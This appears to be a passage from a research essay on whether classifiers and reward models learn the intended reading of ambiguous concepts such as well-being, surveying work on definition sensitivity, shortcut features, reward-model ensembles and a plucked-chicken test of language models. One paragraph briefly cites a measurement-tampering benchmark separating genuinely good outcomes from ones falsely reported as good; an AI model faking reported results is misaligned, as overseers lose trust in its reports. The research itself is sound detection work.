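A list made without the heads could show which readings they missed. For this to work, different definitions have to produce different labels. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, tested this by having three language models label the same texts under competing definitions of six concepts, including protest and hate speech. For definitions $d$ and $d'$ and a set of texts $U$, the share of labels that differ is

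$$\delta(d,d') = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \mathbf{1}\big[\,y_{u,d} \neq y_{u,d'}\,\big],$$

where $y_{u,d}$ is the label for text $u$ under definition $d$, and the bracket counts 1 when the two labels differ and 0 otherwise. With two definitions of "happy", this would estimate the mix rate between them.

Changing a concept's definition altered between 2.9% and 61.0% of labels, depending on the concept and the model. Rewording the definition without changing its meaning altered between 1.4% and 22.2%, always fewer than changing the definition did for the same concept and model. None of the six concepts was a welfare concept.

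The effect of rewording matters for the diaries. If two readings conflict in 10% of entries and a rewording changes 20% of the labels, the conflict disappears in the noise. Written conflict cases would work better, because the readings differ on every one of them. The check could go like this:

1. Ask several language models for definitions of "happy", and have a person remove duplicates and nonsense.
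2. Have a model write conflict cases for each pair of definitions, along with easy cases in the same style on which all the definitions agree. A person checks both sets.
3. Run every head on all the cases. If a head fails the easy ones, the unfamiliar style may be confusing it.
4. Compare each head's answers on the conflict cases with the answers each definition requires.

If none of the heads matches a definition on the list, they have missed that reading. A head that matches none of the definitions may have learned a reading missing from the list, or something no person would recognise.

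Suppose the list has 12 definitions and five heads have each learned a different sensible reading, three of which are on the list. The heads then cover a quarter of the list. Ecologists estimate animal populations from the overlap between two surveys, and the same method gives a total of 12 × 5 / 3 = 20 readings, six more than the 14 found so far. This assumes that a reading found by one route is no more or less likely to be found by the other. If both routes favour obvious readings, the true number is higher. If they tend to find different ones, as the earlier table suggests, it is lower. Nobody has tried this check, and the numbers here are invented.

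The two routes can also be combined. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), researchers collected passages that several language models had labelled differently and asked GPT-5.6 Sol to find the ambiguities behind them. The model then wrote six questions for each label using invented scenarios, so that experts could settle the ambiguities without reading the original transcripts. An engineer could do the same with diaries that the heads classify differently. This would help a person see which of the many differences between two diaries matter.

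*Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) describes sampling possible solutions to a task and asking the question that splits them most evenly. With 12 definitions, four well-chosen yes-or-no cases could isolate one, so the person would not have to consider every definition in turn.

### Training a language model on ambiguous labels

Language models can also serve as the classifiers, and they take shortcuts too. In one series of experiments, researchers trained a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to separate Spanish computer code from English prose. When they tested it on Spanish prose and English code, they found it had learned to tell the languages apart rather than code from prose.

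The researchers repeated this with 663 pairs drawn from 37 features of text. They measured which feature won with log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the answer that feature $A$ requires. For each pair they averaged the log-odds over the two kinds of conflict case, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, and found that a single strength score $s$ for each feature predicted the result well:

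$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\ell_1 + \ell_2) \approx s_A - s_B.$$

If the classifier gives the answer that fits the language 99% for Spanish prose and 90% for English code, the log-odds are 4.6 and 2.2, which average 3.4. The strength scores correctly predicted the winning feature in 92.4% of the pairs left out of their calculation. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) were among the weakest features. Whether a life is going as someone wants might also be a weak feature, since it too depends on the meaning of a whole passage.

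When the model learned to separate confident, happy texts from hesitant, sad ones, it relied on mood, but when it had to separate confident, sad texts from hesitant, happy ones, it relied on confidence. A classifier trained on "happy" might therefore learn the intended feature from one collection of texts and miss it in another.

Describing the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the trained model toward using it, but had little effect on probes, which are simple classifiers that use a language model's internal numbers. So an engineer with a written list of definitions could train a separate classifier for each one on the same diaries. This might be easier than making heads disagree, but the engineer must be able to name each reading.

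Labelled conflict cases also helped. When the researchers added one of the two kinds of conflict case, labelled by the weaker feature, the classifier also got the other kind right in 69% of the pairs. The lead experimenter, who relied heavily on AI tools to run the work, thought the overall explanation was about 80% likely to be correct.

The measurement tampering test by Daniels and colleagues also used language models. ACE was better than DivDis at distinguishing outcomes that were actually good from those falsely reported as good, but another method did better than both.

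### Several reward models instead of one

Developers train chatbots using reward models, which are classifiers that predict which answer people prefer. "Better answer" is as open to interpretation as "better off", and several groups have trained sets of reward models to represent its different possible meanings.

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same roughly 50,000 preferences still disagreed more than noise would explain. Disagreement alone doesn't show that each model had learned a reading a person could name.

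In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), researchers trained sets of eight models to match the share of people who preferred each answer. If 60% of people think the new parent is better off and 40% don't, a weighted set of models can represent that split, which a single model that always sides with the majority can't do. The models ranked answers in distinct ways, and improvement tapered off at around six models. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a method that learns a shared set of features from many people, then uses a few examples from a new user to fit only the weights on those features.

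These methods can learn from disagreements between people, which the psychologist's diaries don't contain.

The 100-head method mentioned earlier is called HyRe. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, give head $k$ the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}},$$

where $L_k$ is the number of the user's labels that the head gets wrong. Suppose 99 heads follow feelings, one follows life as wanted, and a user with the life-as-wanted reading labels only conflict cases. After three labels, the lone head has 17% of the total weight. After five it has 60%, enough to outvote the others. With randomly chosen diaries it would take longer, because most labels would fit all the heads.

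A small reward model scored 88.4% on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. The plain average of 100 heads built on it scored 87.1%, and reweighting the heads raised this to 88.5% with five labels per category and 89.7% with ten. The best possible weights would have given 93.1%, so the heads differed in useful ways that reweighting with ten labels per category did not fully capture. Across 32 sets of preferences, the method improved accuracy by 20%.

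HyRe makes its heads differ by adding the output of a fixed, random network to each one, without penalizing agreement. It gave no improvement on four other datasets, perhaps because no mixture of heads came close to the right rule. A written list of readings could reveal such a gap, but someone would then have to train a new head.

### Armstrong's plucked chicken

Armstrong argued in 2026 that language models are good at discussing concepts that somebody has supplied, but bad at noticing which concepts a new case requires. He says people judge unfamiliar cases in three steps. They notice that something doesn't fit, pick out the features that matter, and weigh those features to reach a verdict. In his view, language models do well only at the third step.

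Armstrong's test adapts the story in which Plato defines a human as a featherless biped and Diogenes holds up a plucked chicken. Armstrong told Claude Fable 5 about a scientist who defines humans by their upright stature and lack of natural clothing. A listener grabs "one of his fellows" by the neck and argues that this fellow isn't a real human, because he is small, pale and a bit stupid. Claude replied that the fellow was clearly human. It recalled the story of Diogenes and suggested that the listener should have grabbed a plucked bird, but it did not mention that the fellow might be a plucked bird.

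Armstrong admitted that the wording was misleading but said this was the point, because real descriptions can mislead too. One commenter objected that the comparison with people was unfair because Diogenes's audience could see the chicken, while the model had only a few words. In response to a suggestion that a program trained to describe scenes could fix the problem, Armstrong agreed that engineers can usually fix a specific failure, but he expected such a program to fail in another new situation. Another commenter thought that language models generalise worse than people, but that people exaggerate the difference.

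The chicken test is weak evidence because it used one prompt and didn't compare the answer with those of human readers, many of whom would also take "fellow" to mean a person. The database experiments are better evidence for part of his argument. Models from late 2026 could usually compute a reading once somebody named it, but often didn't give it unprompted. But the larger model from each company gave both readings two to three times as often as the smaller one, so this weakness may shrink as models improve.

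Armstrong expects models to become very capable anyway, because they can test factual beliefs against the world. He sees no such test for values, so success in mathematics or programming would not show that a model gets values right.

A fairer test for welfare labels, which nobody seems to have run, would give models and people the same descriptions of the deceived spouse, the gambler and the others, without naming any theory of well-being. Researchers could then measure how often each group's responses included questions about whether the spouse's happiness rested on something false, or which of the gambler's desires should count.
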